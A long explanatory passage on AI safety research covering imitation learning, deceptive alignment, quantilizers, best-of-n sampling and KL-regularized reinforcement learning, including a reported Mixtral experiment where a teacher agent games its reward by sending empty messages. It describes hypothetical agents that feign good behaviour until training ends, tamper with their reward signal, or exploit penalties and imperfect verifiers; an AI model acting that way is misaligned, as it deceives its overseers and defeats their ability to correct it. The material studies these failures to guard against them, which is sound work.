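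The beings can't see our world, so they have to pick at random from the worlds they think are worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter point out that the imitator could instead use the hypothesis that its data came from a random world worth influencing, with no beings involved. This hypothesis is the same except that it leaves out the beings and their scheme, so it should be simpler. Both hypotheses also have to specify where in that world the data came from, so including the beings doesn't simplify that part. If the version with the beings were simpler, people would have just as much reason to believe that a demon was broadcasting their lives to them.

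### A subroutine with its own goal

In 2008, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an imitator could be dangerous even if it doesn't misunderstand people. To predict a person well, an imitator may have to decide what to think about next. The part of the program that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. More computing power would help it predict, so it might try to take control of the world's resources.

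Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would first have to know that it can affect the world. To choose between lines of thought, it needs a model of what each choice leads to, and two models could fit its experience:

- In the narrow model, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction, and nothing after that.
- In the broad model, its choices change the state of a particular computer on Earth, which could affect things outside the computer.

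The subroutine's choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the prediction was finished, because engineers carefully make computers work as specified. Both models therefore fit the past equally well, like the distal and proximal models of the magic box. Here, though, the harmless model is simpler, so the subroutine would probably adopt it. It would then have no reason to look for a hardware flaw that would let it influence the world.

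One could object that the subroutine already needs a detailed model of Earth to predict people, and that the computer it runs on is part of Earth. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model would include what the computer actually does, but not what would happen if the subroutine chose differently. To compare its options, the subroutine would need an extra rule that inserts each possible choice into the right place in the model. If that rule had to single out one computer among a trillion, it would take about 40 bits, and the broad model would start with about a trillionth of the narrow model's weight.

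The same kind of reasoning seems to count against Cohen's argument about reward, in which an agent that already models computers and cameras can consider the proximal model with little added complexity. But the reward-seeking agent has been acting in the world all along, so unlike the subroutine, it has already had to learn how its actions affect physical things. How much this disadvantages the subroutine is uncertain, because an imitator trained on text about how such programs work might be able to describe its own position much more simply.

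Another argument, from Yudkowsky in 2023, is that an imitator that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain a planner, which might find that taking over the world is the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter first note that people plan fairly lazily, so the imitator doesn't need a planner that considers every possible use of the world's resources.

A planner takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do, and only produces a plan. Suppose an imitator simulates a person who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. The planner might work out which emails to send, but they remain numbers in the computer's memory unless another part of the program sends them. A plan would carry itself out only if the available actions were writes to that same memory, and simulating a human planner wouldn't involve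 asking for such a plan.

This reply works for a program that only predicts. But if a company connects an imitator's outputs to an email account, the program sends the emails it predicts a person would send. The program would still be following a human-like plan, so the danger would depend on whom it imitates and how well.

### Deceptive alignment

The last argument comes from a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numerical parameters. To train an imitator, developers show the network a situation and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to what the person did. Many different settings of the parameters could fit the data equally well, including these two:

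- The network works out what the person would do and outputs the result.
- The network contains a subroutine with a goal of its own. The subroutine knows that the network is in training and that a poor prediction would lead to changes in its parameters. It therefore lets the network imitate well until training is over, and then uses the network's outputs to take control.

The second case is called deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues argue only that it might happen. Cohen and Hutter add that the original examples involve a kind of reinforcement learning rather than imitation, although Hubinger holds that the argument applies to any form of training.

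The first reply is that the subroutine does not need the beliefs this strategy depends on. Training favors a subroutine only for helping with the current prediction. It can do this while treating its whole world as a computation that ends when the network produces an output. To deceive anyone, it would have to believe that its world continues after the next adjustment of the parameters, and that some later version of the network is still "it". Nothing in the training data requires either belief. People naturally assume that they live in a lasting world because their survival depends on it.

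The other reply is that the subroutine couldn't protect itself from training. To imitate well during training, the network must also contain a part that predicts what the person would do. The subroutine then only approves that part's output every time. As Cohen and Hutter put it, "A rock could do that." A fixed "yes" would do the same job with fewer parameters, and the freed parameters could improve the predictions. Training should therefore gradually remove the subroutine.

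The subroutine could prevent this only by getting training to leave its parameters unchanged. But it can avoid detection only by approving the output, so it can't steer how training adjusts them.

The part of an imitating agent that decides whether to deceive might be safer if it shared its parameters with the part that predicts people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it will slowly lose the ability to recognize artists as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. Similarly, parameters that both predict people and decide whether to deceive should come to specialize in prediction.

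Cohen and Hutter don't consider this reply conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built. They also don't estimate how quickly the subroutine would disappear. A subroutine that reduced the network's accuracy only slightly might last for a long time, and it would only have to last until the end of training. Their first reply doesn't depend on the network's design, but it assumes that knowledge of its situation wouldn't be useful to the subroutine. An imitator would need some of that knowledge to predict people who write about AI training, even if the subroutine didn't need to apply it to itself.

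### The demonstrator as a ceiling

The main drawback of imitation is that the agent's performance depends on the demonstrator's. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator can do only as well as the person it copies, and that superhuman results usually come from performing the same actions faster and more consistently. The demonstrator also has to be an expert, whereas a non-expert can often judge whether someone else has done a task well.

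A faithful imitator would also miss the patterns that people miss. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) asks how often people fail to notice and use patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real, and tentatively answers "very often". An agent that pursued reward could use those patterns.

A person who works on a problem for a year learns along the way. An imitator that copies how people act at any one moment may not copy this learning. Its designers could add another learning method that rewards it for results, but the argument that imitators are safe would not cover what it learned from those rewards.

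*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes to make imitators more capable by training a model to predict the world, including people, and then asking it what people would produce under conditions that have never occurred. For example, the model might predict a paper by a researcher who had another ten years of progress to build on. It could then outperform anyone in its data, though it could not exceed what some conceivable person could do. An imitator would also do better if it sampled only from the best of its possible outputs, as a quantilizer does.

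*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that imitation doesn't keep a system at human level. A language model learns from the writing of a huge number of people, so it could plan with more knowledge than any one person has. It could also use search programs that examine far more possibilities than a person can, and make copies of itself. A thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 10,000 years of human work in one year.

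Running many fast copies of an imitator makes it more useful, but it also weakens the argument for its safety. No demonstrator has ever commanded a thousand fast, tireless copies of themselves, so even a perfect imitator of one person might face a situation with no example in its data. Barnett's question about what people would do with such power would then matter in practice. The cautious imitator would probably ask for help, because its models would disagree about what the demonstrator would do, but people might find it hard to answer a thousand fast copies in time.

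### Language models trained on reward

Early language models such as GPT-3 were close to pure imitators, because their developers trained them to predict the next word of human text. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says ChatGPT differs because it also tries to choose words that would earn a high reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalized for departing from an imitator.

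An imitator that is further trained on reward is no longer a pure imitator. If a pure imitator produces something no person would write, more imitation training would correct the error, whereas reward training can reinforce the same output if it scores well. How much of the imitator's safety remains depends on the penalty for departing from imitation and on how hard the developers train for reward.

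Cohen and Hutter suggest regulating imitators more lightly than agents that plan over the long term, so that burdensome rules for the safer programs don't delay restrictions on the dangerous ones. Under this policy, a company could not claim the lighter treatment for a language model just because its training began with imitation.

The cautious imitator that asks for help isn't available yet. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* notes that nobody has trained a leading language model this way, and that no one knows a practical way to approximate the method. Simpler versions exist. In an experiment by Kunal Menda and colleagues, which Cohen and colleagues cite, an imitator made up of several networks handed control to the demonstrator when the networks disagreed too much, and this made it more robust. But the experiment's environment could restart after a mistake.

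## Quantilizers

An agent that imitates people performs only about as well as they do. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that also keeps to actions people might take but favors those it expects to work best. Its designers choose a fraction q and a base distribution γ, the probability of each action under some policy they trust. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility U and samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer of expected utility.

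If an action scores above the cutoff, the quantilizer takes it with probability γ(a)/q. It never takes an action below the cutoff, and an action exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. The table shows this for the magic-box example, using invented numbers and expected reward as the utility.

| Action | Expected reward | Base | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
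| Do little | 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do ordinary work | 0.5 | 44% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Do excellent work | 0.8 | 5.9% | 59% | 90% | 0 |
| Cover the camera with a 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

A quantilizer is an imitator when q = 1, but at q = 0.001 the quantilizer in this example covers the camera every time, as a maximizer would. Suppose the box shows 0.2 when the agent covers the camera and the expected reward otherwise. The average number on the box is then 0.37 for the imitator, 0.67 at q = 0.1, 0.74 at q = 0.01 and only 0.2 at q = 0.001.

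### The bound and its proof

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, and let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Since Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy. If the trusted policy has an expected cost of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most one in ten thousand. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of, as long as the trusted policy rarely causes them.

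Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected utility while meeting this bound for every non-negative cost. Any strategy that meets the bound must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q, because if an action exceeded that limit, the bound would fail when all the cost came from that action. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within these limits by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

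The theorem applies when designers have a policy they know to be safe but know almost nothing about the possible costs, as a commenter on *Explained Simply* points out. Designers who know more may be able to do better. For example, if they knew that covering the camera was the only harmful action, they could forbid it and let the agent maximize over the remaining actions.

### Why drastic plans stay rare

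Cohen classes quantilizers as violating assumption 2, that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty. A quantilizer may rank seizing control of its reward first, as the plan that would bring the most reward. But if a person in its position would attempt that plan with probability one in a trillion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 attempts it with probability at most one in ten billion.

Better predictions don't weaken the 1/q limit, even if the quantilizer can work out exactly how to take control. An agent with a short horizon, by contrast, becomes more dangerous as it learns to take control faster. But the quantilizer's protection depends entirely on the base distribution. In the table, the base distribution covers the camera once in a thousand times, and a quantilizer with q at 0.01 does so once in ten.

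Commenters on *Explained Simply* discussed whether a superintelligent agent could crowd the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. This could work if the base distribution gave every action equal weight. But if the base distribution describes what people do, all the variations together get only the small probability that a person would choose any of them.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes a quantilizer that gives equal weight to every option. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with high observed reward and stays there. If 50 states qualify and the reward signal is wrong in two of them, the agent has a 96% chance of settling in a state whose observed reward is correct. The result requires such corrupt states to be a small fraction of the total. The agent also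 has to visit the corrupt states before it chooses, which would be a serious problem if one of them gave it permanent control of its reward.

### Satisficers and aspiration-based agents

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. This removes the need to maximize but doesn't rule out extreme actions. For example, a satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would probably reach the required level. MIRI notes that a quantilizer avoids this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

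*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for a target range on several measures at once. The example task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a new target for the remaining steps, so that the expected totals stay within the original range. Many plans usually meet the target, so the designers can make the agent favor cautious ones.

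The guarantee covers only expected totals, so an agent that bought twenty pieces of fruit half the time and none the other half would meet the target of ten. The method also requires a correct model of the environment, including how each action changes the measures. An agent that had to learn these effects from signals could confuse the amount of fruit with the reading on a scale.

Even a modest target can give an agent a reason to remove people who might stop it. One of the researchers working on aspiration-based agents agreed that this was a severe problem and thought such a system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals. The researcher also doubted that choosing at random among acceptable plans would be enough, because dangerous plans might not be rare.

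### Many small choices

Taylor's bound applies to a single decision. If an agent quantilizes each of n steps separately, each step can multiply a sequence's probability by 1/q, so the whole sequence can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q at 0.1 and ten steps, that factor is ten billion.

Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are at least 0.875. The base produces such a pair once in 64 tries on average, so if all the harm comes from these pairs, the expected harm is 64 times that of the base. If the agent instead quantilizes over pairs, it picks at random from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected harm is eight times that of the base.

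In another of Taylor's examples, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is equally likely to do either. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The trades might encode a hostile AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole series could be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

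If the total harm were the sum of the harms from each step, the factor would go back to 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to problems with many steps under an assumption of this kind, and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimization. Taylor's intuition is that quantilizing each step separately is usually safe. But the assumption that harms add up seems least plausible for reward intervention, because a plan to gain power may consist of steps that are harmless on their own.

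An agent can instead quantilize over whole plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q no matter how many steps a plan has. But the agent then selects only once per plan, and choosing from the best tenth of whole plans usually improves performance much less than choosing from the best tenth of actions at every step.

### Unlimited harm and hidden benefits

The bound limits harm only relative to the base, and one very rare action can account for most of the base's expected harm. Suppose a trusted person's actions have a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people, for an expected toll of 0.008 deaths. With q at one in a million, the bound allows an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which is equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Nobody could confirm the original one-in-a-trillion figure by observing people.

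Taylor also points out that ordinary actions may have enormous good and bad effects that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer might keep most of the expected harm while losing the benefit that balanced it.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examined how the best strategy depends on what the designers left out of the reward. The true value of an action is the reward they specified plus a hidden part. The only things known about the hidden part are its possible range and that demonstrators lose at most k from it on average. If the hidden part can only be harmful, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected specified reward minus k/q. The table shows which strategy has the best worst-case guarantee for each range.

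| Range of the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | A quantilizer |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Either a maximizer or an imitator, depending on the numbers |
| No limit on either | An imitator |

Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the designers may have overlooked ways of doing great harm, but not ways of doing great good. Even then, a smaller q raises both the specified reward and the possible loss k/q, and pure imitation may be the best choice.

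### A few bits of choice

One critic considers quantilizers a failure because they are practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits. That is fewer than 7 bits for q = 0.01 and about 40 bits for q = 10⁻¹².

The critic's argument has two parts. First, an optimizer limited to about n bits can do as well as a quantilizer with q at 2⁻ⁿ. In a random list of strategies, one of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the best fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to specify its position. Second, if the base favors strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of the base, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will do at least as well. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied, so the critic saw no reason to expect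 more from quantilizers.

This equivalence compares how well the two agents score, not how much harm they do. Its second half also fails for many bases. A 40-bit message that would give the agent control of its reward may be one in a trillion among all 40-bit messages, but far rarer among those a trusted person would write. A perfect optimizer would send it anyway, while a quantilizer with q set to one in a trillion would almost never send it. The objection therefore shows that a small number of bits is no protection without a trustworthy base, which Taylor's bound already implies.

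The critic's measure is more useful for showing how little a quantilizer adds to its base. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q samples and keep the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that this is a lot of computation for log₂(1/q) bits of improvement. Ten bits take about a thousand samples, and 40 bits about a trillion. Developers might get more from the same computing power by training a larger model.

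### When the base distribution is learned

Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, so the designers would probably have to use a learned imitator as the base. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that a one-in-a-trillion quantilizer would probably be very useful and still unlikely to take over the world if its base were an exact copy of the human policy. But even a good imitator can't be certain in a new situation. It may be almost sure what a person would do and still give a one-in-a-million chance to each of many other actions because it can't rule them out.

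A one-in-a-trillion quantilizer can multiply a plan's probability by up to a trillion. If a drastic plan starts with a probability of one in a million, this bound doesn't limit it at all, and the agent can choose it as freely as anything a person would really do. In Cohen's words, "you're not really quantilizing anymore, you're really just optimizing."

A larger q lowers the risk of choosing a drastic plan, but the small probabilities that the imitator assigns to such plans add up. If it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to each of a thousand drastic plans, their total probability is one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks them all at the top will choose one of them 10% of the time.

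*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar concern about language models. Developers could ask a model to write as a good person describing how to do a task, and use its answers as the base. Most answers might be safe, but in a few the model might be playing someone who only claims to be good, or a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A smaller q makes the agent more likely to select one of these answers, because the highest-scoring answers may come from the most capable characters.

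Cohen thinks a base like the cautious imitator in the previous section might solve this problem. The quantilizer would then rarely have drastic plans to choose from, but it would depend on people being available whenever the imitator asked for help.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the specified reward differed from the true one. The quantilizers ranked human demonstrations by the specified reward and learned to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner trained on the specified reward.

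| Task | Specified reward | What the reinforcement learner did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (a jumping robot) | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | The game's score, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

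The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner at all three tasks, which supports the idea that staying close to demonstrations limits the damage from a bad reward function. But they clearly improved on plain imitation only in Hopper. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball.

The amount of data may explain part of this. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball, so the best 1% of the pinball games was only about four games. Carey also notes that the theorems assume access to the true base distribution, whereas these agents learned to approximate the selected part of it from samples.

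### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong's wiki page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers already use a similar method, best-of-n sampling, with language models. A model writes n answers to the same question, and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The chance that a particular answer is among the n samples is at most n times its probability under the model, so best-of-n has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. As Taylor's optimality result implies, best-of-n scores slightly lower than that quantilizer. The best of ten answers is at the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

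Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n with a small Llama model, drawing up to 512 samples per question and choosing among them with a reward model. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems), it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Choosing one of 512 samples uses only nine bits of selection, so a fairly weak search was enough to find answers that the reward model scored far too highly.

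Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so if it peaks and starts to decline, it can't recover.

How soon the decline begins depends on the base and the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, 2025) proved that best-of-n can be optimal if n is well chosen and the base gives enough probability to good answers, but that it gets worse once n is too large. Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) found that the best selection method also depends on how the highest reward scores are distributed.

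Yu and colleagues reduced the losses by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K questions. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtracted the error from its score. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples rose to 81.1%. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard rose to 11.0%, but choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%, so the reward model made the selection worse on these unfamiliar problems.

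In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect some level of optimization to be best. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed goal causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. But even with little information, an agent can improve on the base by optimizing some goal weakly enough and staying close to the base. Their agent is penalized for departing from the base, whereas a quantilizer samples from a fixed fraction of it.

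The theorem doesn't specify how weak the optimization has to be. Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to find the peak for best-of-n, using examples with both the reward model's score and the true reward. Developers can collect such examples for mathematics problems, where they can check the answers, but not for plans that would permanently take control of the reward. They would therefore have to choose q without knowing which values are dangerous.

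## Reinforcement learning held close to a learned imitator

Best-of-n sampling has to draw many samples for every answer. Developers can build the selection into the model instead. They start with a base model that predicts human text, train it further on reward, and subtract a penalty for departing from the base. Like quantilization, this is a form of mild optimization, which pursues a goal without pushing it to the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, in which training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

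E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R is the reward, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favors responses that are unlikely under π₀. The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes, and a policy that stays near the base has fewer chances to exploit them.

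*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β). The table applies this formula to the magic-box example from the previous section.

| Action | Expected reward | Base | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0.2 | 50% | 13% | 1.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
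| Do ordinary work | 0.5 | 44% | 53% | 24% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Do excellent work | 0.8 | 5.9% | 32% | 66% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Cover the camera with a 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 8% | 48% | 99.7% |

As with a quantilizer, moderate optimization mostly produces excellent work, and stronger optimization produces tampering.

### The price of a drastic plan

If the base gives a plan a probability of one in a million, an agent that follows it with certainty has a KL divergence from the base of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. This total is the same however long the plan runs. KL divergence adds up over the steps, but once the agent has taken the unlikely first steps, the base may well predict the rest. Over 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time), 13.8 nats averages about 0.014 per token.

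The reward from a plan can keep growing, though. If controlling the camera raises reward by 0.4 per step, it brings an extra 400,000 over a million steps. A penalty of 13.8 × β outweighs that only if β is above about 29,000. Designers could instead set a fixed KL budget for the agent's whole lifetime, but this limits only the average departure, so a budget of one nat would still let the agent follow the one-in-a-million plan about 9.5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also departs from its base by one nat, but it can't make any plan more than 2.7 times as likely.

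KL divergence firmly protects against anything the base would never do, because the divergence is then infinite. Some other measures lack this property, including total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 5%, an agent could have a 5% chance of following a plan that no person would ever follow. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proves that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize reward, even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

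A KL penalty also doesn't control which way the policy moves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training with automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. It finds that the penalty ensures a low probability of cheating only if the base model rarely cheats and the policy stays close to it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a way to cheat that incurs little KL penalty when a model earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Changing a long chain of reasoning would be penalized at many tokens, so training favors changing only the few tokens of the final answer.

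### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

Suppose people never take a certain action, but a good imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from people. Training makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to what people do. But safety depends on KL(agent ‖ people), which is small only if people might do what the agent does.

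The main theorem of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows how a capable agent could exploit this gap. The imitator in the theorem assigns prior weight to every computable model of the trusted people's behavior, halving the weight for each extra bit in the model's program. For any such model, there is a second program that acts like it until some event E happens and then maximizes reward. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then.

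If the second program is always 100 bits longer, these programs together have at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the imitator's weight when E first happens. An agent that starts maximizing reward at that point therefore departs from the imitator by at most 100 × ln 2 nats (about 69) over the rest of its lifetime.

In general, for any computable utility function U with values between 0 and 1, and any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy with an expected utility above v whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most about

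K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

One bit is about 0.69 nats. K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches through policies, and the number v × ξ determines when the search stops. Adding up rewards takes very little code, and E can be a simple event. The third term is the hardest to estimate, but choosing v so that v × ξ is a simple number can make it small.

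The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something like taking control of the reward, and the agent is capable enough to find out how. If both are true, a budget above the bound gives no assurance of safety, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. The agent can imitate them without using any of its budget until something simple and new happens, and then use the whole budget to act differently from them.

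More data helps very little. It makes simple new events rarer, but the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, for an agent at step 1,000,003, reaching step ten million would be a new event, and it takes only a few bits to describe. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

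Nobody can run the ideal predictor in the theorem, and real imitators can make the opposite mistake, overconfidence. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks. Away from the demonstrations, the networks' predictions were often poor, yet their predicted spread shrank almost to zero. If the difference between the agent's average action and the network's stays the same, dividing that spread by 100 multiplies the main part of the KL penalty by 10,000. These large penalties made learning slow and unstable.

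Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem by using an imitator that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations. This is sensible for learning a task, but it also reduces the penalty for departing from the imitator in the new situations that are dangerous according to the theorem.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether a real language model behaves like the imitator in the theorem, Cohen and his coauthors used Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text. In a simulated conversation, Mixtral played a student and the agent, whose base policy was also Mixtral, played a teacher. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

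The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy network that can't exceed a given KL budget per conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 or 20 nats.

When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then also said nothing, and the rating program scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. Much of its divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence every time, but it used almost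 all of the allowed divergence to make silence more likely.

An agent that followed a pattern found in one of every 22,000 human conversations would diverge from human conversation by about 10 nats. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent's behavior therefore probably diverged more from that of real people than from Mixtral's.

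Doubling the conversation's length without raising the KL budget left empty messages about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. The lower average KL divergence per token did not make the agent's behavior more normal. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

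The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator toward simple behavior that people rarely show, with little measured divergence from the imitator. It doesn't test whether near-optimal plans in the real world would be simple enough to exploit in the same way, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter argued that if an agent can work out what would bring reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behavior would be. Another replied that reward can apply to more than normal behavior, since people might reward a cure for malaria even if no person would take some of the steps toward it. A third suggested also checking whether a summary of the whole response looks normal, since a strange conversation can consist of tokens that each look ordinary.

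### A base that withholds probability

The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator that asks for help as the base. It gives each action only the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. Suppose one model gives an action a probability of 0.1 and another, equally weighted, gives it 0.4. A policy that always takes that action diverges from the base by ln 4, or 1.4 nats, if the base averages the models, but by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, if the base is the cautious imitator.

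As long as the true human policy is among the models the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than a person would. The agent's KL divergence from the person is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a limit on the second also limits the first. Any finite limit rules out actions the person would never take, but a limit of 13.8 nats still allows an action the person might take once in a million times.

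In an extreme case, the cautious imitator gives every action a probability of zero. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and when it does, people have to choose the action for it.

The exact method also takes far too much computation to run. The researchers think a group of separately trained models might be a step toward it. They are reluctant to recommend using such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of human behavior.

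### Errors that outgrow the penalty

Even if the base is perfectly trustworthy, the protection depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

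Suppose a policy increases the probability of a reward error larger than t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the expected reward. The table shows how far the policy must move from the imitator to do this when the error is heavy-tailed and when it is light-tailed.

| Error above | New probability | KL cost if the base probability is 1/t³ | KL cost if the base probability is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
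| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can raise its expected reward by any amount, with almost no KL divergence from the base, by very rarely producing responses with enormous reward errors. The rest of the time it acts like the base, so the true value of its responses hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues prove that selecting only responses above a very high reward can fail in the same way, so heavy-tailed errors are also a problem for quantilizers with a very small q. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

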